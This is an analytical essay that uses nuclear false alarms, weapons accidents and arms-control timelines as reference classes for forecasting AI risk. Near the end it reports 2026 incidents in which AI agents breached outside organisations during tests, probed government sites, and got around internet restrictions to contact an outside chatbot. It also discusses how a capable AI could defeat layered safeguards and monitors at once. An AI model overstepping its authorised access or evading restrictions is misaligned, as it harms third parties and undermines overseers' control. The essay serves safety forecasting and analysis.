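In the model, the most likely value for the average time needed to explain an alarm is 3.5 minutes. At that value, about 75% of alarms would still be unexplained after one minute, and about 1% after 15 minutes. A missile from another continent allows roughly 15 minutes to decide, while one from a submarine near the coast may allow almost none. If both countries credibly kept their submarines far from each other's shores, the median estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

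The crisis rate comes from Hellman's work, with a most likely value of 2% a year. Each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, so the two countries would be in crisis about 0.16% of the time on average, yet crises account for about half of the risk.

The model has almost no data on the final decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) assumes that in a crisis, every probability of launch from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods, it uses an average of one third, the result of applying Laplace's rule of succession to one case without a launch. These averages reflect ignorance, since nobody has evidence that leaders would launch so readily. Replacing them with one in a hundred would cut the estimated risk more than thirtyfold.

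Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values drawn from the plausible range of each input. The median result was 0.9% a year and the average was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm periods, the median falls to 0.3% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. Beard reports a single range of 0.001% to 7%, which appears to combine the bottom of the second range with the top of the first.

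The top of the range is too high to have been the annual risk for the whole period. Graves points out that at 7% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 70 years would be 99%. Barrett and colleagues used 37 years without war only as a rough check that would rule out an average estimate above 8% a year. If they had used those years as evidence in the model, the highest estimates would have lost the most weight.

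The alarm data are also old. NORAD stopped publishing its counts in the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the rates haven't changed much since. They recommend paying more attention to the ranges than to any single number. Their median is close to Hellman's later 1% but doesn't independently support it, because they took the crisis rate from him and his figure covers every cause of nuclear war.

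### Declining to guess and borrowing a ratio

Hellman's chain and the false-alarm model each cover only some of the ways a nuclear war could start. Baum and colleagues tried to cover them all and listed 14 scenarios. In some, a state intends to strike first, while in others it wrongly thinks it is retaliating. Adding up the rates for all 14 would give a total rate, but they think this would take too much guesswork without an agreed view of how close past incidents came to war.

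They also explain why the last factor is unlikely to be constant. In their account, a state uses nuclear weapons when its inclination to do so rises above its threshold. Outsiders can't measure the inclination or the threshold. Tension with a rival or a false alarm can raise the inclination, and a change of leader can move the threshold.

Graves rejects this kind of caution. When someone dismissed his probabilities as "rank speculation", he answered that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as calling the risk negligible. His answer is fair if people would otherwise ignore the danger. But someone who declines to choose between 0.02% and 7% can still plan for both, and a made-up figure in the middle would hide how much is unknown.

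In his post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Alexey Turchin, a writer on global risks, uses the ratio of near misses to accidents in other fields. He cites industrial research that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and other surveys that found 300, 600 or 3,000. He uses 100 and assumes about one near miss a year, counting epidemics and other global dangers as well as nuclear incidents. He concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

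A commenter varied the ratio and the rate of near misses within reason and got estimates from 0.2% to 63% for the chance of nuclear winter in a century. Turchin replied that the public may know of only one in ten nuclear near misses, which would raise the estimate.

The ratio of near misses to accidents is the weakest part of the argument. A factory can calculate its ratio because it has had both, but nuclear forces have had no accidental war, so their ratio is unknown. The ratio also depends on which near misses are reported, so a factory that reports every slippery floor will have a far higher ratio than one that reports only collapsing scaffolds. Baum and colleagues list 20 mistakes, about 2.8 a decade. A ratio of 100 would put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war at 0.28%, and a ratio of 3,000 would put it at 0.009%.

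| Estimate | Initiating event | Value of the unobserved step | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Crisis over Cuba, 2% a year | 10% to 50% for nuclear use, then 10% to 50% for full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible in calm periods | False alarms at 1977 to 1983 rates | One third on average in calm periods, one half in a crisis | Median 0.9%, range 0.02% to 7% |
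| Barrett and colleagues, launch only in a crisis | The same | One half on average | Median 0.3%, range 0.001% to 5% |
| Graves | Incident like 1962 or 1983, once in 57 years | 30% to 60% | 0.3% as reported, 0.8% from his inputs |
| Turchin | Near miss of any global catastrophe, about one a year | 1 in 100 | About 1% |

### Two ways to read a long list

People draw opposite conclusions from a long list of near misses. Some think it shows that war was often close. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes many points in the Cuban Missile Crisis when incomplete information, subordinates' actions or mistakes could have caused escalation. Others think the list shows that safeguards work, since every incident ended without war. Beard partly agrees with both. He regards near misses as a regular feature of nuclear forces and thinks that calm judgment usually prevents war. But he thinks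 that with so many incidents, even a low chance of failure is too dangerous.

The table shows how much can be inferred from the number of near misses, using three lists of different lengths. For each list, it gives the chance of no war if each near miss had a 10% chance of causing one, and if each had a 1% chance. The last column estimates the annual risk of war by spreading the incidents over 81 years and using Laplace's rule for the chance that any given incident leads to war.

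| Incidents counted | No war if each had a 10% chance | No war if each had a 1% chance | Estimated annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (the Chatham House list) | 25% | 88% | 1.1% |
| 20 (mistakes listed by Baum and colleagues) | 12% | 82% | 1.1% |
| 59 (their full list without the Second World War) | 0.2% | 55% | 1.2% |

A longer list of near misses implies a lower probability that any one incident would cause a war, but it also means more incidents. These effects almost cancel out, so all three estimates are close to the 1.2% that Laplace's rule gives for 81 years without nuclear use. Knowing only the number of near misses therefore barely changes a forecaster's estimate of the annual risk.

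How far the incidents went is much more informative. In the NORAD data, a second type of sensor seemed to confirm only 6 of 999 alarms, so checking it ruled out more than 99% of them. None of those six reached the president. If officers passed on half of such alarms, the chance of stopping all six would be under 2%. If they passed on one in ten, it would be 53%, and if they passed on one in 100, it would be 94%. The data are therefore strong evidence that officers passed on fewer than half of such alarms, but can't show whether the rate was closer to one in ten or one in 100.

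There is almost no evidence about how often leaders would launch after a false warning. One Russian president received a false warning in 1995 and did not launch. That outcome is only about twice as likely if leaders launch one time in 100 as if they launch half the time. Five such cases without a launch would favour the lower figure by more than twenty to one. Distinguishing one in 100 from one in ten with the same confidence would take 32 cases without a launch.

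The false-alarm model contains a small example of the disagreement. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the rate of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion. Fewer alarms on record provide less evidence that officers catch them, so the model gives each alarm a higher chance of getting through.

Most of the reassuring evidence also comes from calm periods. In a crisis, NORAD could have treated a sensor failure as a sign of attack and given intelligence warnings of a likely attack as much weight as radar or satellite data. One false alarm might then have convinced officers that an attack was under way. The safeguards that caught almost everything in peacetime could have failed together during a crisis.

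Better evidence would come from incidents during crises, especially from what leaders believed and what changed their minds. The case for safeguards is strong if planned checks stopped most of these incidents, but luck mattered more if the incidents ended because a radio happened to work or an unusually calm officer happened to be on duty. Bennett recommends close study of individual cases partly because it can trace how each one developed and doesn't require many cases.

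### What an AI version would need

The method would be more useful for forecasting AI than the nuclear numbers. To use it, a forecaster needs an initiating event that everyone counts the same way, a known set of safeguards, and conditions stable enough for last year's figures to apply next year.

AI developers have not agreed on what counts as an initiating event. NORAD held a conference whenever a sensor indicated an attack, so it could count every alarm, serious or not. One AI company could count each time a model tried to exceed its permissions, but another might count only the attempts that succeeded. The two companies' rates would differ even if their models were equally dangerous.

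Safeguards are easier to list, and include a model's safety training, software that monitors its actions, limits on what it can access and human approval for risky steps. Developers can also test these safeguards far more thoroughly than anyone can test a president, by putting a model through the same simulated emergency thousands of times. The results could be used to estimate the factor that is missing for nuclear weapons, if the model behaves the same way in a real emergency.

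But the model's formula is easy to misuse if safeguards fail together. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in 10,000. If a capable AI system could get around all four at once one time in 100, the combined failure rate would be about one in 100. Nuclear data can't show how common such failures would be.

Conditions are the least stable part of such an estimate. Barrett and colleagues could assume that the basic design of missile warning systems had stayed the same since about 1975. A reader of Turchin's post objected that nuclear history is too old to predict the next half-century because the world is changing too fast. The objection is stronger for AI, where a single new model can make last year's incident count out of date.

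The formula for decision time carries over to AI best, because it describes any investigation that has to finish before a deadline. If a company needs an hour on average to work out why an AI agent is behaving strangely, and the agent could do irreversible damage in 30 minutes, about 61% of dangerous cases would still be unexplained when the damage was done. Companies can measure both times. Giving people longer to respond could reduce the risk even if the number of alarms stayed the same, much as moving submarines would reduce the risk of nuclear war.

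For AI, a forecaster would also have to estimate how often a system that gets past every safeguard causes a catastrophe, and nobody has observed that either. Such a system might delete some files, attack a power grid or do something much worse. Nuclear war doesn't require this step, because a missile launch is already the event the forecaster wants to predict.

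## Nuclear weapons accidents as a safety record

Between 1950 and 1980, American nuclear weapons fell from aircraft, burned on runways and sank in the sea, and one was thrown out of its silo when the missile beneath it exploded. None caused a nuclear explosion. The US military calls a serious nuclear weapon accident that creates no risk of war a "broken arrow", and officially lists 32. The danger in these accidents came from the weapon itself, whereas false alarms and crises could have led to war only if somebody had ordered a launch. That makes the accidents the closest nuclear equivalent to an AI system doing damage that its developers never intended.

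### What the military counts

The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the terms that the US Navy used in 1978.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | A possible accidental or unauthorised detonation that could start a war with the Soviet Union |
| Broken arrow | An actual or possible detonation without that risk, a fire or non-nuclear explosion in a weapon, radioactive contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon, or a danger to the public |
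| Bent spear | Any other significant incident with a nuclear weapon |
| Dull sword | A minor incident with a nuclear weapon |
| Faded giant | An accident with a naval reactor or other naval nuclear equipment |

Some people use a further term, "empty quiver", for a lost or stolen weapon, which the Navy counted as a broken arrow.

An accident can count as a broken arrow even if it could not have caused a nuclear explosion. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of these accidents, says this was true of 16 of the 32 accidents on the official list, in some cases because the bomb was incomplete or had no nuclear material in it. He also thinks the definition misses more dangerous events. Lightning striking a nuclear missile would not automatically count, although dropping a bomb without its nuclear core into the ocean does.

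In January 1961, at Lakenheath air base in England, an American F-100 fighter dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire and engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's explosives went off. The American and British governments denied the accident, and it is not on the official list. The list includes a very similar F-100 fire at a Pacific base two years earlier, although the bomb's nuclear core was not near the aircraft in that case.

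### The official list and the longer ones

*How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the Pentagon's official count of nuclear weapons accidents rose from 17 in its first list, in 1968, to 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980. The final list leaves out four launch accidents with Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962, although the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them. Its compilers also dropped two events that were on the first list. They reclassified one of these, in which a warhead fell about eight feet aboard a Navy ship and was dented, as a significant incident.

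Schlosser used freedom of information requests to obtain the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, dated October 1967. By his count, it describes about 1,000 events between July 1957 and March 1967, while the official list has 21 accidents for the same period. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) with Schlosser mentions a 1970 study, ordered by the weapons laboratory Sandia, which found that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* gives at least 700 such events and 1,250 weapons for about the same years, probably based on the same research.

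Schlosser accepts that many of these events were trivial, but some were not. In 1960, for example, a crew unloaded a fully armed bomb from a Navy aircraft. Nobody has sorted the longer lists by how close each event came to a nuclear explosion, so the number of dangerous accidents could be 16 or several hundred.

Much less is known about accidents in other countries. The Soviet submarines K-219 and *Komsomolets* sank in 1986 and 1989 with nuclear weapons aboard, and both sinkings would count as broken arrows under the American definition. Schlosser expects there were many more Soviet accidents, because the country had a high rate of industrial accidents, but that is a guess. He says nobody knows how many nuclear weapons accidents have happened worldwide.

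### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb had failed or been set off by the accident. Weaver adds in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the fourth, a low-voltage switch, had failed on other aircraft because of shorted wires or human error.

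The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes Sandia's analysis of both bombs. The first bomb's parachute opened and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence, but its switch stayed on "safe". The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its main battery never started. When that bomb hit the ground, the impact turned its switch to "armed" and broke the contacts inside. The first bomb's switch worked as intended, but a crash could move the same kind of switch to the wrong setting, as happened in the second bomb.

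The Center for Defense Information put each bomb's yield at 24 megatons, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2022) give 4 megatons. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) compares one bomb to 260 Hiroshimas, which fits the lower figure.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground. The safeguards against a nuclear explosion worked, but the blasts scattered plutonium over farmland, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. Another bomb landed in the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it.

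Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. Its four hydrogen bombs burned and again spread radioactive material. Both bombers had been on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Weaver says the military cancelled the programme the day after the Thule crash, though the Center for Defense Information describes a more gradual end.

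The last accident on the list happened on 18 September 1980 at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. A repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel exploded, killing one person and injuring 21. The blast threw the warhead about 600 feet, but it stayed intact. The warhead was much harder to set off than the missile, whose safeguards did not keep a small mistake from causing an explosion. The Air Force counted 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, so there had been warnings.

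### One-point safety and the one-in-a-million standard

As a safeguard, crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs in a separate container and inserted it shortly before use, so a bomb without its core could burn or explode in a crash without any nuclear reaction. In the late 1950s the military moved to sealed-pit weapons, which have the core built in. These were quicker to use and could fit on missiles, but engineers now had to prevent a nuclear explosion in a weapon that always contained everything needed for one.

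Reese, in material for a US military medical course, explains that if a crash or fire sets off a weapon's explosives at one point, they do not crush the core evenly enough for a nuclear explosion. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at one point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. One-point safety does not cover electrical faults that fire all the detonators as designed, which was the danger at Goldsboro.

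In March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set two limits on the chance that a fault in a weapon would cause a nuclear explosion before anyone had armed it:

- **Normal conditions:** one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- **Accidents and other abnormal conditions:** one in a million each time a weapon is exposed to one.

The Department of Defense still uses these limits. Before Walske set them, officials often quoted probabilities without making clear whether they applied to one weapon or the whole arsenal, or to a year or a lifetime. Some probabilities included the chance of an accident, while others were conditional on an accident having happened. Weaver reports that this confusion made it hard to tell whether a weapon met the standard.

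Engineers cannot directly test for probabilities as small as one in a million. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012) estimates that such testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever build for the weapons. Designers instead combine safeguards, such as a barrier that blocks stray electricity and a vital part that melts and stops working before a fire can destroy the barrier. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 would together meet the one-in-a-million limit, but if a single cause, such as a very hot fire, could defeat both, the probability of failure might be much higher.

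### What 32 accidents can prove

The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* notes that some people took the lack of nuclear explosions as evidence that the weapons were safe. This is weak evidence. We can apply the calculation that gave a 95% upper bound of 3.6% a year for nuclear use to 32 accidents. The upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion is then 8.9% per accident, about 90,000 times the one-in-a-million limit.

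| Accidents without a nuclear explosion | 95% upper bound per accident |
|---|---|
| 16 (those on the official list that might have caused one) | 17% |
| 32 (the whole official list) | 8.9% |
| 1,000 (roughly the number in the 1967 document) | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Collecting 3 million accidents would take nearly two million years at the rate of official accidents between 1950 and 1968. The longer list appears to give a much better bound only because it counts a minor wiring fault the same as a plane crash, and hundreds of minor faults are little evidence of what a weapon does in a fire.

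Another problem with using the list to judge modern weapons is that it ends in 1980 and contains mostly older designs. Engineers developed the current approach to safety after 1968, and half of American weapons still lacked it in 1990. Even a much longer list of this kind could not confirm that newer weapons meet the standard. The engineering case for those weapons may be good, but it rests on computer models, component tests and the assumption that their safeguards are independent, rather than on a record of accidents survived.

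A review in the 1970s concluded that nobody could calculate the chance of a nuclear explosion in some kinds of accident, or even show how unsafe a particular weapon was. Senior officials still decided that more studies and gradual improvements would be enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet.

### Accidents per weapon

The table gives accidents per weapon-year, meaning one weapon in the stockpile for one year. A rate per calendar year would count 1950, when the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons, the same as 1966, when it had about 31,000. The weapon-years are calculated from stockpile figures that the US government has declassified.

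| Period | Official accidents | Accidents per year | Weapon-years | Accidents per 10,000 weapon-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1955 | 5 | 0.8 | 6,900 | 7.3 |
| 1956 to 1960 | 15 | 3.0 | 48,000 | 3.2 |
| 1961 to 1968 | 11 | 1.4 | 228,000 | 0.5 |
| 1969 to 1980 | 1 | 0.1 | 314,000 | 0.03 |

The accident rate per weapon fell by a factor of about 15 after 1968. If the rate had stayed the same from 1961 to 1980, the chance of so few accidents after 1968 would have been about one in 2,000. The official list has had no additions since 1980.

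The end of airborne alert explains only part of this fall. The descriptions link Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule to the programme, but without those three, the rate for 1961 to 1968 would still have been about 11 times the later rate. Most of the others happened on the ground or on flights that were not part of the programme. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, and the military gradually relied more on missiles. The B-47, the bomber with the most accidents on the list, left service in 1965.

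Weapons on airborne alert were nevertheless far more likely to be in an accident than the rest of the stockpile. The Center for Defense Information says that 6 to 50 bombers were in the air at a time. Even with four bombs each, they carried at most 200 weapons, less than 1% of the stockpile, but they had 3 of the 11 accidents from 1961 to 1968. Over seven years, that is one accident for every 120,000 to one million flight hours. A single rate for the whole stockpile hides this difference because most weapons were in storage or on missiles.

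### Whether the organisations learned

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can go wrong. But Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that organisations can run dangerous systems with very few accidents if they put safety first, train constantly, keep backups and learn from mistakes.

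Scott Sagan tested both views against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and mostly sided with Perrow. He noticed, for example, that the bomber that crashed near Thule had been monitoring a radar station there, which was meant to warn of a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the station, the United States could have lost both at the same moment, which might have looked like the start of a war.

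Several official accidents also fit Perrow's argument, because safety measures helped cause them or created new risks. In 1957 a bomb fell from an aircraft near Albuquerque while the crew was removing a locking pin. Crews took these pins out for takeoff and landing so they could drop the bomb in an emergency. After another bomb fell on South Carolina in 1958, the Air Force told crews to lock the bombs in place, which made accidental drops less likely but crashes more dangerous. In 1964 two airmen were repairing the security system of a missile silo when a small rocket fired and knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor.

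The large fall in accidents per weapon supports the more hopeful view. Some of the fall came before 1968, while airborne alert was still running, although the growing number of weapons in storage would have lowered the rate even without greater care. Weapon design also improved. But the organisations learned slowly, and often only when an accident became public. The two F-100 fires began in almost the same way, two years apart. Sandia recommended in 1959 that the military report every accident to the civilian agency responsible for the weapons. Yet two of Sandia's leading safety engineers first saw the 1967 list decades later, when Schlosser showed it to them.

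Officials also resisted warnings from inside the weapons program. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon should be retired or modified. According to the National Security Archive's 2022 collection, officials mostly delayed, and some reacted angrily when Sandia showed them burned circuit boards to demonstrate the danger. The Pentagon did not permanently stop loading one worrying missile on alert bombers in peacetime until 1990, after press reports and interest from Congress.

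Perrow and Sagan therefore better explain the 1950s and 1960s, when serious accidents kept happening despite strict military discipline. The later decline shows that such accidents did not have to continue at a constant rate. However, much of the improvement seems to have come from flying fewer armed aircraft rather than flying them more safely. That is compatible with Perrow's view that people should abandon some dangerous systems altogether.

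### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) reached real outside systems without authorisation during tests or training.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

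On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). OpenAI disclosed that on 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

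That makes at least six incidents in about six months, without counting the government websites. The American military had 1.6 official accidents a year between 1950 and 1968, so the nuclear rate looks too low for AI. But the comparison is rough, because there is no agreed AI equivalent of a broken arrow, and some of the AI incidents might be closer to bent spears. None caused a catastrophe, but with only six incidents, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per incident is 39%, which is even weaker than the nuclear bound.

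AI developers have disclosed their accidents much faster. The public waited 53 years for Sandia's detailed analysis of Goldsboro, while METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic took at least about three months to disclose its earliest incident. Disclosure may have been faster partly because the victims were other organisations, which could speak publicly, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI had identified the cause. If an agent escapes its test environment but stays inside the developer's network, only the developer may ever know. The gap between 21 official nuclear accidents and about 1,000 recorded events is a reason to expect that many smaller AI incidents remain private.

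The denominator is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Forecasters can look up how many weapons the United States had each year, but they have no public count of how many agents developers run, for how long or with what access. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700. Palomares could also be counted in two ways, as one crash or as four bombs, but that choice changes the count only by a factor of four. Airborne alert suggests that a forecaster would also want a separate rate for capable agents with access to outside systems, since a few of those could account for most of the danger.

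AI incidents are, in principle, easier to investigate independently than nuclear accidents. For decades, the experts who examined nuclear accidents mostly worked for the military or the weapons laboratories, and secrecy kept others from checking their work. An outside group studied the Hugging Face attack within weeks, but it depended on OpenAI for access, and no outsider has published a comparable study of the other incidents.

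Companies also changed their behaviour quickly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. By contrast, airborne alert continued for seven years after Goldsboro. But a quick response is not always effective, and another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions about ten weeks after the July attack. OpenAI then imposed a broader pause on tool-using work with its most capable models and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards.

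That pause resembles the end of airborne alert, because both removed the risk by stopping the activity. The Air Force could stop permanently partly because missiles had taken over some of the bombers' job. AI companies have no obvious substitute for agents that use tools, so they have a strong reason to start again. The fall in nuclear accidents after 1968 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when they do.

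## How long nuclear arms control took

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis began. But they didn't sign a treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987, 42 years after Hiroshima. Forecasters estimating how soon governments might agree to limit AI can find a nuclear precedent for almost any answer between a few months and several decades, depending on which event they count from.

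### The same treaties on different clocks

The table compares the time since Hiroshima with the negotiating time, which runs from the start of formal talks to signature.

| Agreement | What it did | Signed | Time since Hiroshima | Negotiating time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | December 1959 | 14 years | 1 year 6 months |
| Hotline agreement | Linked Washington and Moscow directly | June 1963 | 18 years | 6 months |
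| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned all nuclear tests except those underground | August 1963 | 18 years | 4 years 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Barred more countries from getting the bomb | July 1968 | 23 years | 2 years 10 months |
| SALT I | Limited missile launchers and missile defences | May 1972 | 27 years | 2 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty | Abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | December 1987 | 42 years | 6 years |
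| START I | Cut long-range nuclear forces | July 1991 | 46 years | 9 years 1 month |
| New START | Cut them further | April 2010 | 65 years | 11 months |

The times from Hiroshima to the arms control treaties are long partly because they include years when there was nothing to negotiate about. The main Soviet missile that the INF Treaty abolished, the SS-20, entered service in 1976. The treaty was signed in 1987, 42 years after Hiroshima but only 11 years after the missile that prompted it.

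A single treaty can also have several plausible starting dates. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, nine years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Formal talks opened in Geneva in October 1958. The treaty came ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis began, and the final round of talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. The ten-month figure leaves out four years of earlier talks in which diplomats had already explored most of the options, so it could mislead forecasters who expect a scare to produce an AI treaty.

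### A forecast from five classes of agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, used figures like these to forecast an AI agreement. The agreement would include the United States and China and regulate the training of AI models that might escape human control. He began with a weighted average of five reference classes.

| Class of agreement | Clock | Mean time | Weight | Contribution |
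|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 years | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 years | 20% | 0.78 |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | Joining the NPT to the agreement taking effect | 9.4 years | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 years | 20% | 0.58 |
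| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 years | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 100% | 4.5 years |

The average combines three kinds of time interval. The intervals for inspection agreements are the longest and contribute two-fifths of the total. Without them, the average would be 3.3 years. The last class is a subset of the one above it, so Guest counted some agreements twice. He acknowledged that this overlap makes the data look less variable than they are.

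Guest then adjusted the average for what he expected of AI. He thought frightened leaders would negotiate faster than usual, although they might stall while they learned more about the danger. He also started counting when concern about extreme AI risks becomes widespread enough to make drastic measures politically possible, rather than when formal talks begin. He thought this change would add only a few months. His final forecast was about four years from that moment of widespread concern to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

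The forecast applies only if serious negotiations take place. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even after alarm had spread in both countries and campaigners had pushed hard for an agreement. This combines a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on the deal they wanted with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. With a median of four years for the negotiations, the estimate implies about a 20% chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm and 38% within eight. Quoting Guest's headline figure of four years without the 40% makes an agreement sound much more likely than he thought it was.

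### Talks that came to nothing

Guest looked hard for data on how many proposed international agreements governments actually reach, and found none. Data on negotiating times can't fill this gap because they cover only talks that ended in a signed agreement.

The most important missing case is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or control the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The officials and scientists who designed the scheme doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a peaceful plant from a military one. Under their scheme, only the authority could run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Baruch added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

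The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and keep its veto. The commission approved the American approach in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and reported a deadlock in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb the next year.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) conclude from this history, in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical plans, but that the support may be shallow and partly cynical. Some people backed international control while expecting the other side to refuse it. A forecaster who sees politicians endorse a global AI authority should therefore not assume that they will give it any power.

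Some agreements are signed but don't take effect. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after less than three years of formal talks, but thirty years later it is still not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty may have done some good anyway, since North Korea was the only country to test a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2024.

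The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed seven agreements to limit their nuclear forces between 1972 and 2010, counting SALT I as one. The talks took about 26 years in total, or a little under four years per agreement. SALT II (1979) and START II (1993) never took effect, so a rough correction for such failures is to divide the 26 years by the five agreements that did, which gives just over five years each. This figure is still too low because it leaves out talks that never produced a treaty and years when the two sides were not negotiating.

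### How long the treaties lasted

The three best-known treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian missiles have all ended. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the part of SALT I that restricted missile defences.

| Treaty | In force | Lasted | How it ended | Years of on-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | October 1972 to June 2002 | 29 years 8 months | The United States withdrew so that it could build missile defences | None |
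| INF | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 years 2 months | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating | 13 |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 15 years | Its term ran out | 9 |

Inspections under the INF Treaty and New START ended well before the treaties did. INF inspections stopped on schedule in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

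Averaging these three lifetimes would understate how long arms control lasts, because the Antarctic Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT are all still in force after more than half a century. The surviving treaties mostly restricted things the great powers could do without. Nobody badly wanted nuclear weapons in Antarctica, and the nuclear powers could still test underground after 1963. An AI agreement that limited what the leading developers most want to build would be more like the treaties that ended.

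New START has expired, and no replacement is in sight. Its main limits were 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles on each side (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what should follow. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer. In October the Kremlin's spokesman called for urgent talks and predicted that they would be long and complicated.

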